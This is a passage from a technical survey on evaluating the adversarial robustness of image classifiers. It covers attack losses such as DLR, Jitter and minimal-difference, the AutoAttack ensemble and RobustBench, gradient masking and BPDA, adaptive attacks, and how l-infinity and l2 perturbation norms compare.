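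Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) applied the idea to APGD in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*. Their basic hybrid uses cross-entropy in the initial phase, which computes one gradient before the main loop, and DLR after that. The table gives their results for four networks of the same architecture, with one run of 100 steps per untargeted attack. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

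| Attack | CIFAR-10, l-infinity | CIFAR-100, l-infinity | SVHN, l-infinity | CIFAR-10, l2 | Seconds on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.44% | 72.58% | 95.56% | 95.16% | |
| APGD on cross-entropy | 70.28% | 44.06% | 68.27% | 84.45% | 213 |
| APGD on DLR | 68.23% | 39.59% | 66.21% | 83.86% | 216 |
| DLR, then cross-entropy | 69.55% | 43.01% | 67.51% | 84.06% | 215 |
| Cross-entropy, then DLR | 67.67% | 39.00% | 65.11% | 83.68% | 215 |
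| The same with extra initial steps | 67.44% | 38.94% | 64.72% | 83.65% | 215 |
| Targeted APGD | 67.29% | 38.81% | 64.02% | 83.63% | 1,241 |

On the CIFAR-100 network, the best hybrid comes within 0.13 points of the targeted attack in about a sixth of the time. On SVHN, the gap is 0.7 points.

The order of the losses may matter because, in l-infinity, APGD's very large first step sends every pixel value to one edge of its range, and the remaining steps start from there. DLR is weakest at this first step, because on a confidently classified image its gradient mostly separates the runner-up from the third class. The cross-entropy gradient instead pushes the true class down as hard as it pushes all the rivals up combined. Al-Najjar and Jelasity did not test this explanation. They also don't describe what happens to APGD's stored best loss when the attack switches losses. Cross-entropy is positive,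 while DLR is at most zero until the label changes, so comparing the two directly would stop APGD from recording any progress. A reimplementation can avoid this by recomputing the stored value with the new loss.

The extra initial steps in the best hybrid maximise the negative of targeted DLR, with the class that currently ranks tenth as the target. The numerator of this loss is the true class's lead over the tenth, but the true class's logit also appears in the denominator, and lowering it shrinks the denominator proportionally more than the numerator. The loss therefore rises when the logits of the true class and the tenth class fall and those of the third and fourth classes rise, which makes more classes competitive with the true class. The attack switches to ordinary DLR when the tenth-ranked class stops changing from step to step for most images in the batch. Al-Najjar and Jelasity chose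 the tenth rank without tuning it.

The targeted attack took 5.7 times as long as untargeted DLR on the CIFAR-100 network and 8.1 times as long on the l2 network. Both ratios are below nine, the number of targets, because an image can leave the evaluation once one target succeeds. If the first run broke every image that could be broken, only the survivors would go through the other eight, and the ratio would be 1 plus 8 times the share of correctly classified images that survive. That gives 5.3 and 8.0, close to the measured ratios. Since the ratio rises with the share of survivors, a hybrid saves more time on more robust networks.

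The hybrid saves less time when it needs restarts. On a CIFAR-100 network from RobustBench, the best hybrid with five restarts took 5,225 seconds and left robust accuracy at 44.67%, while the targeted attack took 8,991 seconds and left it at 44.51%.

Al-Najjar and Jelasity suggest that a hybrid should replace APGD on DLR in AutoAttack. However, the standard version of AutoAttack already includes targeted DLR, and the choice of untargeted attack hardly matters when the two are combined. On the CIFAR-100 network in the table, all five combinations ended between 38.76% and 38.84%. On the RobustBench network, adding plain DLR to the targeted attack gave 44.31%, slightly better than adding either hybrid, even though plain DLR was the weakest of the three alone. A hybrid is most useful when an evaluator can do only one run per image, for instance while comparing many versions of a network during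 development.

### Why the loss matters less on the l2 network

The gap between the weakest and strongest attacks was 0.82 points on the l2 network, against 2.99 on the CIFAR-10 network in l-infinity and 5.25 on CIFAR-100. The l2 gap is smaller partly because targeted APGD broke only 11.5% of all test images there, compared with 25.2% and 33.8% on the other two networks. As a share of the images that the targeted attack broke, APGD on cross-entropy fell short by about 7% in l2, 12% on CIFAR-10 in l-infinity and 16% on CIFAR-100. By this measure, cross-entropy is still less of a handicap in l2, but by a factor of about two instead of four or six. For DLR the shortfalls are 2%, 4% and 2%, so the l2 network is not unusual with that loss.

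The images that the attack succeeds on at this radius probably lie close to a decision boundary, with one wrong class scoring clearly above the others. The gradients of the three losses then point in nearly the same direction. The directions differ more on CIFAR-100, because cross-entropy spreads its weight over 99 wrong classes.

Croce and Hein's l2 results fit this account. On five CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 0.5, APGD on cross-entropy always gave lower robust accuracy than APGD on untargeted DLR, but only by 0.3 to 0.6 points. Targeted DLR gave robust accuracy 0.4 to 2.0 points lower than untargeted DLR on these networks, and 2.6 points lower on an ImageNet network at an l2 radius of 3. Targeted runs are therefore worth including in l2 evaluations too.

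### Jitter

Schwinn and colleagues designed their Jitter loss to reach more classes without a separate run for each. It divides the logits by the largest absolute logit so that their scale doesn't affect the loss, then multiplies them by 10 and applies the softmax function. At every step, the attack adds fresh Gaussian noise to the resulting probabilities. The loss is the Euclidean distance between these noisy probabilities and a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere.

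The noise works by changing each class's weight in the gradient of the distance. That weight depends on the difference between the class's probability and its correct value, so the noise makes the attack push towards a different mix of incorrect classes each time. The same noise doesn't affect cross-entropy, which uses only the true class's probability. On Jin and Rinard's network, the Euclidean distance lowered robust accuracy by only 0.16 points more than rescaling alone, and adding the noise lowered it by another 10.59 points.

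Jitter gave a lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy, margin and DLR on all 19 networks tested. Its lead over the best of the other three was 13.8 points on Jin and Rinard's network, but the median lead was 0.52 points. Schwinn and colleagues chose Jitter's noise level separately for each network by trying five values on 100 images. This tuning adds only about 1% to the running time, but the other losses had no such adjustment.

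Jitter does not replace targeted runs. The next table combines Schwinn and colleagues' results for six CIFAR-10 networks with Croce and Hein's results for nine targeted runs on the same networks.

| Network | DLR, 1 × 100 steps | Jitter, 1 × 100 steps | Jitter, 5 × 200 steps | Targeted DLR, 9 × 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | 51.29% | 47.85% | 43.62% | 41.74% |
| Wong | 47.05% | 44.49% | 43.45% | 43.22% |
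| Engstrom | 53.09% | 51.08% | 50.83% | 49.32% |
| Rice | 56.00% | 54.36% | 53.66% | 53.43% |
| Hendrycks | 57.23% | 55.94% | 55.10% | 54.94% |
| Carmon | 60.88% | 60.08% | 59.90% | 59.54% |

A single Jitter run recovers about one third to two thirds of the advantage of the targeted runs. With a similar number of steps, Jitter comes closer to the targeted runs but is still weaker on every network.

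### The minimal-difference loss

Some attackers need the model to predict one particular wrong label. For this stricter goal, the targeted margin loss compares the target's logit with the highest of all the others. In *Constrained Gradient Descent*, Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022) found a weakness in this loss. Pushing down the highest logit can let another class take its place, and the two may alternate until the run ends, without the target's logit ever becoming the highest. The researchers attacked 512 CIFAR-10 images on each of two networks. At some radius, the prediction changed to the same class at least ten times for 226 images on Ding's network and 265 on Wong's.

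Their minimal-difference (MD) loss adds up every logit's excess over the target's:

$$\mathrm{MD}(x, t) = \sum_i \max(0,\; z_i + \delta - z_t)$$

The attack minimises this sum. The constant $\delta = 10^{-15}$ handles ties. If the target's logit is 2 and the others are 2.5, 2.4 and 1, the loss is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. Its gradient pushes down the 2.5 and 2.4 logits at once and is zero for the logit of 1. The margin loss would push down only the 2.5 logit.

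APGD with the MD loss found on average 0.6% to 4.5% more adversarial examples than APGD with the best of the cross-entropy, margin and DLR losses, on seven CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 16/255. These are relative increases in the number of adversarial examples found, not percentage points of robust accuracy. The running time was practically the same with all four losses.

The gain does not carry over directly to robust accuracy, where any wrong label counts as a failure. If two wrong classes alternate as the top prediction while the target class scores lower, the classifier has already failed. Lin and colleagues themselves used a version of the margin loss for untargeted attacks.

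Their comparison also shows that a loss's overall rank is a poor guide to which individual images it will break. On Ding's network, DLR found the fewest adversarial examples of the five attacks tested, yet it broke an average of 79 images per 10,000 attempts that the other four all missed. DLR broke 258 images that cross-entropy missed, and missed 522 that cross-entropy broke.

### Several losses at once

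Guo, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *MOS-Attack*, optimise several losses together instead of running an attack for each. Their attack keeps a small set of perturbed copies of the image, fewer than the number of losses, and asks that every loss be high on at least one copy. In its simplest form, for losses $f_1, \dots, f_m$ and perturbations $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_K$, the objective is

$$\max_{\delta_1, \dots, \delta_K} \; \min_i \; \max_k \; f_i(\delta_k)$$

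Suppose two copies are scored on three losses. The first copy scores 3, 0 and 1, and the second scores 0, 2 and 1. The best scores for the three losses are 3, 2 and 1, so the attack should work next on the third loss, which has the lowest. An exact minimum would make the attack jump from one loss to another, so Guo and colleagues replace the minimum and maximum with smooth approximations and let APGD update all the copies together.

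The full version uses eight losses: cross-entropy, margin, DLR, a variant of cross-entropy and four that other researchers had found by automated search. Guo and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet it outperformed both the leading single-loss attacks and a set of eight separate attacks, one per loss. They also picked three losses that complement each other, based on how the losses shared copies, and report that this smaller version also outperformed existing attacks.

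Each extra copy adds two queries per step, which must be counted for a fair comparison. The equal weights may also be a problem because the losses have different scales. DLR never falls below −1 on a correctly classified image, while the margin loss on a network like Atzmon's can be in the negative thousands. The minimum would then depend almost entirely on the margin loss until the label was close to changing.

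*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) uses more classes more simply, by replacing the margin between logits with a margin between probabilities, which depend on every logit through the softmax denominator. The paper shows that the gradient of this loss is a weighted combination of the targeted and untargeted cross-entropy gradients. The loss is therefore again sensitive to the scale of the logits, as cross-entropy is.

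## AutoAttack and checks for a failed attack

Every loss described so far fails on some network, and an evaluator cannot know in advance which one will. Croce and Hein therefore combined four attacks in AutoAttack and fixed all their settings. An image counts as broken if any of the four makes the network misclassify it, so one attack's failure on an image raises the measured robust accuracy only if the other three also fail.

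| Attack | Runs | What guides it | Queries per surviving image |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | 1 run of 100 steps | gradient of the loss | 200 |
| APGD on targeted DLR | 9 target classes, 100 steps each | gradient of the loss | 1,800 |
| Targeted FAB | 9 target classes, 100 steps each | gradient of a logit gap | about 2,700 |
| Square Attack | 1 run | scores only | 5,000 |

### How FAB and Square Attack work

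FAB (fast adaptive boundary attack) is a minimum-norm attack, and it succeeds if the smallest perturbation it finds fits within the radius. At each step it treats the boundary between the true class and the target class as flat and moves to the nearest point on it, without using a loss function. Suppose the target's logit trails the true class's by 0.6, and the gap shrinks by 3 for each unit added to one pixel and by 4 for each unit added to another. A flat boundary would then be 0.6/5 = 0.12 away in l2 and 0.6/7 = 0.086 away in l-infinity. Multiplying all the logits by a constant scales the gap and its gradient equally, so these distances don't change. FAB also pulls each step back towards the original image to keep the perturbation small.

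Croce and Hein chose the targeted version of FAB because it needs only the gradient of the gap between two logits at each step. The untargeted version needs the gradient of every logit, which takes too much time and memory with 1,000 classes.

Square Attack is a black-box attack, meaning it uses the classifier's scores but not its gradients. It changes a randomly placed square of the image and keeps the change if the loss improves. The first squares cover about 80% of the image, and later ones are smaller. Croce and Hein use a schedule of sizes designed for 10,000 queries but stop at 5,000, so the run never reaches the smallest squares.

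### Why the ensemble scores below its best member

Two attacks can leave the same robust accuracy and still break different images. Here is an invented example with eight images, all correctly classified before the attack:

| Image | APGD on cross-entropy | Targeted APGD | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | broken | broken | broken | broken | broken |
| 2 | broken | broken | broken | | broken |
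| 3 | | broken | broken | | broken |
| 4 | | broken | | | broken |
| 5 | | | broken | | broken |
| 6 | | | | broken | broken |
| 7 | | | | | |
| 8 | | | | | |
| Accuracy left | 75% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 25% |

In this example, the best single attacks leave 50% robust accuracy, and the ensemble leaves 25%. Gains on real networks are much smaller. On about two thirds of the 49 deterministic networks that Croce and Hein tested, AutoAttack improved on its best single attack by less than 0.1 percentage points. The largest gain was 2.17 points, on a network by Wang and Zhang where FAB left 29.10% and the ensemble left 26.93%.

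*Less Is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) measured what each stage adds, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images per network. The table shows l-infinity results for two of the four networks. The first is an ordinary adversarially trained network, and the second relies on obscuring its gradients. Query counts are cumulative and averaged over all images.

| After this stage | Robust accuracy, ordinary | Queries | Robust accuracy, masked | Queries |
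|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | 71.4% | 196 | 34.4% | 142 |
| Targeted APGD | 67.8% | 1,440 | 23.3% | 610 |
| FAB | 67.8% | 3,290 | 23.3% | 1,210 |
| Square Attack | 67.8% | 6,683 | 13.7% | 1,766 |

On the ordinary network, FAB and Square Attack used almost 80% of the queries and broke no additional images. On two other adversarially trained networks, they broke one more image in total. Melis and colleagues conclude that the two APGD attacks find nearly all the breakable images when a model doesn't mask its gradients. That is a fair point about compute, but an evaluator often finds out that a network masks its gradients only by running something like Square Attack. A small sample would be enough for this check. On the masked network, Square Attack broke about 40% of the images that the earlier attacks had failed to break, so running it on 100 of them would have been plenty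 to expose the problem.

### The 2020 evaluation

The 49 networks came from recent defence papers. Croce and Hein used the original weights when they could get them and otherwise retrained the networks. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than published on every network except Qin and colleagues'. The difference was more than 10 points on 13 networks and more than 30 on eight. Some of the published figures came from a subset of the test set, so sampling error may explain part of the smaller differences, but not those above 10 points.

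The corrections changed the ranking of the defences. Zhang and Xu had reported 68.7% robust accuracy for their CIFAR-10 network, almost 22 points above the published figure for Mądry's. Under AutoAttack, its robust accuracy was 36.45%, nearly 8 points below Mądry's 44.04%. The robust accuracy of an MNIST network by Taghanaki and colleagues fell from 64.25% to zero.

Used alone, targeted APGD brought accuracy below the published figure on 45 of the 49 networks, FAB on 39, APGD on cross-entropy on 21 and Square Attack on 17. Targeted APGD was also the most dependable, never leaving accuracy more than 12 points above the best result of the four. The others each had at least one very poor result. APGD on cross-entropy left 89% accuracy on a network with no robustness. FAB broke no images on Xiao and colleagues' network. Square Attack left 71.43% accuracy on a network by Chan and colleagues where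 targeted APGD left 0.53%.

### The public leaderboard

AutoAttack is the standard test on RobustBench, a leaderboard maintained by Croce and colleagues. The maintainers run it themselves on submitted networks, and a separate column lists the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has achieved. They accept only networks that have mostly nonzero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and do not run an optimisation loop while classifying. Defences that break one of these rules often stop standard attacks without making the network much more robust, and no standard attack works reliably against all of them.

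In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for l-infinity had 99 entries, including one undefended network for comparison. The top entry was an adversarially trained network with a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of at most 73.71%. Its training used 300 million extra synthetic images.

MeanSparse would have ranked first by AutoAttack score alone, at 75.28%. It takes the first-place network and adds an operator that removes small variations from the network's internal features. Under AutoAttack, the operator appears to add 1.57 points of robust accuracy. When evaluators ran APGD with a substitute gradient for the operator, robust accuracy fell to 73.10%, below that of the network without it. The same happened with a second MeanSparse entry, which fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, below the 71.07% of the network it is built on.

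For 16 of the 99 entries, another attack has found a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack. In 11 of these, the difference is 0.13 points or less and comes from adding the MultiTargeted attack. In the other five, it ranges from 0.37 to 11.1 points. This record is reassuring for adversarially trained networks, but it is weak evidence about entries that nobody has tried to break by other means.

### Randomised defences

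A classifier with a random component, such as noise added to its input, gives a different gradient on every pass, so an attack that follows a single gradient partly follows noise. The usual remedy is to average the gradient over many passes at the same point, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT).

Suppose one pixel's gradient is normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. A single pass gives the right sign 63% of the time. Averaging 20 passes reduces the standard deviation to 0.67 and gives the right sign 93% of the time. This takes 20 times as many queries, or 4,000 for a 100-step run.

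Croce and Hein's version of AutoAttack for randomised networks combines this averaging with a Square Attack that tests each change over 20 passes. This version omits FAB, which stops on or very near the decision boundary, where a small random variation can restore the correct label. Robust accuracy was below the published value in all nine evaluations, and more than 10 points below it in seven. For one version of ME-Net, a defence by Yang and colleagues, it was 26.3%, compared with the published 52.8%.

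Averaging doesn't guarantee a tight upper bound on robust accuracy. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) describes a CIFAR-10 network whose units behave like coupled oscillators with random starting states. The randomised version of AutoAttack, with 20-fold averaging, left 76.63% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 71.29% for the best earlier randomised defence in the paper. The paper also reports a transfer attack, which makes adversarial examples on one network and tests them on another. Examples made with PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50 left only 70.59%, 6 points less than AutoAttack did with full access to the defended network. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may lower the figure further. It is already below the 71.29% for the earlier defence, so the claimed lead is gone, though that 71.29% is also an upper bound and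 could fall.

### Preprocessing that hides the gradient

Some defences process the image before classifying it, for instance by compressing it or rounding its pixel values. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so the gradient that reaches the pixels is zero.

Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 on the 0–255 scale. A pixel becomes 96 whether it starts at 100 or 101, so the gradient through the rounding is zero and the attack has no direction in which to move it. Yet raising the pixel from 100 to just above 104, well within a radius of 8, would change the rounded value to 112. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) avoids this problem by running the real defence on the forward pass and replacing the rounding on the backward pass with a smooth function, here the identity, whose derivative is 1. If the classifier's gradient at 96 is positive,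 an attack with steps of 2 moves the pixel from 100 to 102, 104 and 106, which the defence rounds to 112.

The best substitute depends on the defence. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) tested three substitutes with 50 steps of APGD on cross-entropy in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*. Against thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of on/off values, robust accuracy was 18.5% with the identity and 3.7% with a small trained two-layer network. On three networks with JPEG compression, the identity did best. Yao and colleagues suggest that the trained substitutes overfitted to the limited data.

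An attack can fail even when it uses the correct gradient. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct each image with a neural network before classification. With a compressor called Hyperprior, accuracy was 78.84% under PGD with the true gradients, 48.76% under black-box PGD, and 0.98% under BPDA with a substitute network. Compressors that produce more realistic images lost only a little accuracy under the same kinds of attack, so gradient masking doesn't seem to explain their robustness. At a radius of 16/255, however, BPDA sometimes lowered their accuracy more than PGD with the true gradients did.

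When preprocessing is iterative, a gradient-based attack must also differentiate through many steps. Diffusion purification, for example, adds noise to an image and then uses a generative model to remove it step by step. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, reports that Kassis and colleagues found that evaluations of this defence had computed wrong gradients through those steps. Their tool, DiffBreak, computes them correctly.

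### Attacks fitted to the defence

An adaptive attack is one that the evaluator designs after studying how a particular defence works. Carlini and colleagues consider evaluations without one to be of very limited use, but attempting one does not guarantee a reliable evaluation. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences, although the papers proposing them had all attempted adaptive evaluations. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and the attacks used nine loss functions. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

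Yao and colleagues built a tool that automatically searches over combinations of known parts: attack algorithms and their settings, loss functions, and changes to the network such as BPDA or removing a layer. (They call it A3, but it is unrelated to the A3 of Liu and colleagues.) It first uses APGD on cross-entropy to find the version of the network that is easiest to attack. It then tries 64 candidate attacks on 100 images, tests the best 16 on 200 images and the best 4 on 400, and selects the best one. It repeats this search twice on the images that survive, which yields a sequence of three attacks. Each candidate attacks the altered network, but its adversarial examples count only if they fool the original.

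They compared the tool with AutoAttack on 24 defended networks, and gave AutoAttack gradient averaging and BPDA where the defence called for them. On ten networks the tool lowered robust accuracy by 3 to 51 points more. A few of the results show where the gains were:

| Defence | AutoAttack | Automated search |
|---|---|---|
| Carmon, adversarial training | 59.53% | 59.51% |
| Wu, adversarial training | 60.04% | 60.01% |
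| Wu with random rotation of the input | 49.53% | 41.99% |
| Xiao with adversarial training, at 4/255 | 64.91% | 17.70% |
| Stutz, with a detector | 77.64% | 26.87% |

A fixed ensemble seems adequate for testing adversarially trained networks, since the search improved on it by at most 0.08 points on the five leading networks tested. It is a poor test of more unusual defences. Stutz and colleagues' defence rejects images that look adversarial, so an attack must change the label and avoid detection, and AutoAttack has no loss for avoiding detection. The search needed eight attacks in sequence to reach 26.87%. The 17.70% on Xiao's defence took a search of about 26 hours, followed by 38 hours of attacks on one graphics card.

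These results weaken Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion but don't overturn it, because the search can only recombine what people have already invented. In one test, Yao and colleagues removed a black-box attack that was known to reduce a defence's accuracy to 0.16%. The search found a different attack that reduced it to 2.31%, which is low enough to show that the defence fails. On another network, the search reduced accuracy to 3.07%, where Tramèr and colleagues had reached 0% with a hand-made attack.

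People still have to do this work for new defences. The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence, which combines a network's internal features at several noisy resolutions, had a reported robust accuracy of 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) found that its randomness and ensembling both masked the gradients. Their adaptive attack reduced these accuracies to 11% and 14% at a radius of 8/255.

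An earlier version of their paper reported incorrect results because a bug made the perturbations ten times larger than the defence allowed. An attack gives a valid upper bound only if its perturbations stay inside the radius, so measuring the norm of the final images is safer than trusting the projection code.

### Warning signs

A few cheap checks can reveal that an attack has failed, even if they don't show how to fix it.

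A black-box attack has less information than a gradient attack and should not outperform it. If it does, the gradients are probably misleading the gradient attack. AutoAttack therefore prints a warning if Square Attack, its black-box attack, lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished. Croce and colleagues added this warning after Square Attack lowered robust accuracy by more than 10 points on Xiao's network. Running Square Attack with 30 restarts then lowered it from 18.50% to 7.40%. Square Attack can also outperform gradient attacks on ordinary adversarially trained networks. On Mądry's MNIST network, robust accuracy was 88.56% under Square Attack and 90.57% under both versions of APGD.

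The absence of a warning proves much less than a warning does. RobustBench does not flag either MeanSparse network. Habibi and colleagues' network kept 81.81% accuracy under Square Attack, well above its accuracy under the gradient attacks, and they took this as the expected order. Only the transfer attack showed that they had overestimated the network's robustness. Transfer is especially worth trying when a defence is built on top of another network. A defence based on differential equations had 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, and adding APGD examples made on the underlying network lowered this to 64.20%.

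Accuracy should reach zero at a radius of 255/255, because the attacker can then turn any image into any other, including one that the classifier assigns to a different class. An attack that leaves some accuracy at this radius has missed adversarial examples. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) ran this check on small networks that read ballots. With cross-entropy, neither APGD nor PGD reduced accuracy to zero, and a momentum-based relative of PGD left 16% accuracy on one network. The check requires one extra run and no knowledge of the defence. Passing it is weak evidence that an attack is strong, since an attack can succeed with unlimited changes and still be poor at 8/255.

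As in the doubling test, robust accuracy that stays flat with more steps may mean that the attack is stuck. Habibi and colleagues ran PGD with 10 steps and with 100. In l2 at radius 0.5, robust accuracy barely moved, from 82.32% to 82.11%, while the transfer attack reduced it to 78.52%. In l-infinity it fell from 79.80% to 76.10%, which they took as a sign of informative gradients, yet the transfer attack beat 100-step PGD by an even larger margin than in l2. A steady decline shows that the gradients contain some information about where the adversarial examples are, but not that they lead to most of them.

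Cross-entropy and DLR serve the same goal, and when the gradients are useful, attacks with the two losses usually give robust accuracies within a few points of each other. A large gap means that at least one attack has failed. On Kim and Wang's CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy was 56.64% under APGD with cross-entropy and 35.93% with targeted DLR. Both attacks can also fail together, so a small gap doesn't show that either worked. On Xiao's network, the two results were less than 8 points apart, but both overstated robust accuracy by more than 20 points.

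## How l-infinity and l2 perturbations differ

An image that a model classifies correctly under all l-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255 may still have an adversarial example within an l2 radius of 0.5, and the reverse also happens. How the two radii compare depends on the number of pixel values in the image.

### Converting a radius between norms

For a perturbation of $d$ pixel values,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\;\|\delta\|_\infty$$

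The l2 norm of a perturbation equals its l-infinity norm when only one value changes. It is largest, at $\sqrt{d}$ times the l-infinity norm, when all $d$ values change by the same amount. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an l-infinity perturbation that moves every value by the full 8/255 has an l2 norm of $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255 \approx 1.74$, about 3.5 times the usual l2 radius of 0.5. ImageNet classifiers often take images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values. Moving every value by 4/255 in such an image gives an l2 norm of 6.09, about twice the l2 radius of 3 in Croce and Hein's 2020 evaluation.

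| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity radius | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| l2 norm of a full l-infinity perturbation | 1.74 | 6.09 |
| l2 radius | 0.5 | 3 |
| l2 radius as a share of that norm | 29% | 49% |
| Change per value if an l2 attack spreads evenly | 2.3/255 | 2.0/255 |
| Share of values that an l2 attack can move by the full l-infinity radius | 8% | 24% |

A ball is the set of perturbations within a given radius, and neither the l-infinity ball nor the l2 ball contains the other on either dataset. On CIFAR-10, an l2 attack can change a single pixel value by 0.5, which is 16 times the l-infinity limit of 8/255. An l-infinity attack can change all 3,072 values by 8/255, while an l2 attack can change only 254 of them by that much. The l2 ball is larger relative to the l-infinity ball on ImageNet, so equal gaps between l-infinity and l2 results on the two datasets do not mean the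 same thing.

The inequality also converts a guarantee in one norm into a guarantee in the other, but the converted guarantee covers only small perturbations. A proof that a CIFAR-10 classifier is correct on an image for all l-infinity perturbations up to 8/255 covers l2 perturbations only up to 0.031. A proof for l2 perturbations up to 0.5 covers l-infinity perturbations only up to 2.3/255.

In practice, l-infinity attacks produce perturbations fairly close to the maximum l2 norm that their radius allows. In *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples*, Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2020) ran l-infinity PGD on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031, which allows an l2 norm of up to 1.72. The perturbations had an average l2 norm of 1.40 on an undefended network and 1.64 on one trained against l2 attacks.

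### A linear classifier in 3,072 dimensions

A linear classifier makes it possible to calculate exactly what each attack can do. Its score is $w \cdot x + b$, with one weight per pixel value, and it labels the image correctly as long as the score is positive. The score on the original image is the margin. Leaving the pixel range aside, the strongest l-infinity attack moves every value by the full radius against the sign of its weight. The strongest l2 attack moves each value in proportion to its weight. They lower the score by

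$$\text{l-infinity: } \epsilon\,\|w\|_1 = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| \qquad\qquad \text{l2: } \epsilon\,\|w\|_2$$

The sum of absolute values, $\|w\|_1$, is the l1 norm. Here are two classifiers whose weights both have an l2 norm of 1:

| Weights | Margin | Score after l-infinity attack at 8/255 | Score after l2 attack at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 weights of 0.018 | 0.6 | −1.14 | 0.10 |
| One weight of 1, the rest 0 | 0.3 | 0.27 | −0.20 |

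The evenly spread weights have an l1 norm of 55.4, so the l-infinity attack lowers the score by 1.74 and succeeds easily. The l2 attack lowers it by 0.5, which is not quite enough. With a single weight, the l1 norm is 1, so the l-infinity attack can lower the score by only 0.03, while the l2 attack still lowers it by 0.5.

If a linear classifier has $k$ equal nonzero weights with an l2 norm of 1, their l1 norm is $\sqrt{k}$. At the usual CIFAR-10 radii, the l-infinity attack is then stronger than the l2 attack when $k$ is above 254 and weaker when it is below, with the two equal at 254. Normally distributed weights are less even, but the l-infinity attack still lowers the score by about 1.39. The l-infinity attack is therefore the harder test at these radii unless the classifier's weights are concentrated on a small part of the image.

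Training against l-infinity attacks pushes a linear classifier towards concentrated weights. It rewards a large margin minus $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, and for a given l2 norm, the l1 norm is smallest when few weights are nonzero. Neural networks are not linear, but Araujo and colleagues measured something similar in them. They ran l2 PGD on an undefended network and on one adversarially trained against l-infinity attacks. The perturbations had an average l2 norm of 0.83 on both, but the largest change to any one value averaged 0.075 on the undefended network and 0.20 on the adversarially trained one. An l2 step is proportional to the gradient, so the adversarially trained network's gradients were probably concentrated on fewer pixels.

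### Comparing volumes

Araujo and colleagues also give a geometric argument for why defences against l-infinity attacks do not protect against l2 attacks. They choose the two radii so that both balls have the same volume. For CIFAR-10, this pairs an l-infinity radius of 0.03 with an l2 radius of about 0.8. They prove that the fraction of their volume that the two balls share goes to zero as the number of dimensions grows.

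A random point in the l-infinity ball of radius 1 has $d$ values, each uniform between −1 and 1. The square of each value averages 1/3, so when $d$ is in the thousands, the point's l2 norm is almost always close to $\sqrt{d/3}$, or $0.58\sqrt{d}$. The l2 ball of equal volume has a radius of about $0.48\sqrt{d}$, so nearly every point in the l-infinity ball lies outside it.

For CIFAR-10, the paper lists a bound of $10^{-578}$ on the common share, but the last line of its proof gives only about $10^{-13}$. The $10^{-578}$ figure also appears in the paper's first version, *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training* (Araujo, Meunier and colleagues, 2019), where the proof used 2/3 instead of 1/3 for the average square. Even $10^{-13}$ is negligible, so the error does not affect the argument.

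The choice of equal volumes matters more. At the usual CIFAR-10 radii of 8/255 for l-infinity and 0.5 for l2, the l2 ball is much smaller than the l-infinity ball, and about a fifth of the l2 ball's volume lies inside the l-infinity ball. In high dimensions, volume is extremely sensitive to the radius. On ImageNet, an l2 ball of radius 2.95 has the same volume as an l-infinity ball of radius 4/255. Raising the l2 radius to 3 multiplies the volume by about $10^{1200}$ but would hardly change what an attack can achieve.

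A more basic problem is that Araujo and colleagues get from volume to robustness by assuming that adversarial examples are uniformly distributed. A uniformly random perturbation is just noise, which rarely fools a classifier. Their own experiments also contradict the assumption. They ran the minimum-norm attack of Carlini and Wagner in l2 on an undefended network, and 70% of the adversarial examples lay inside both balls, where a uniform distribution would put almost none. After training against l-infinity attacks, the share fell to 29%, and the other 71% lay inside the l2 ball only. This supports the claim that l-infinity training leaves l2 adversarial examples in place, but the volumes do not explain why.

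None of the images perturbed with PGD in l2 were inside the l-infinity ball, with or without training. This is weaker evidence about where adversarial examples exist, because PGD tends to use its whole radius even when a smaller change would be enough.

### When robustness in two norms is impossible

For some data, no classifier can be robust in both l-infinity and l1, as Tramèr and Boneh proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019). Their data has two equally likely classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and two kinds of features:

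- One strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p_0$, which is at least one half, and $-y$ otherwise.
- Each of $d$ weak features is normally distributed with mean $y\eta$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta = \alpha/\sqrt{d}$ for some positive constant $\alpha$.

The attacker may use an l-infinity radius of $2\eta$ or an l1 radius of 2. The theorem is that every classifier's error rates under the two attacks average at least 50%. A classifier that always answers $+1$ already achieves an average of 50%.

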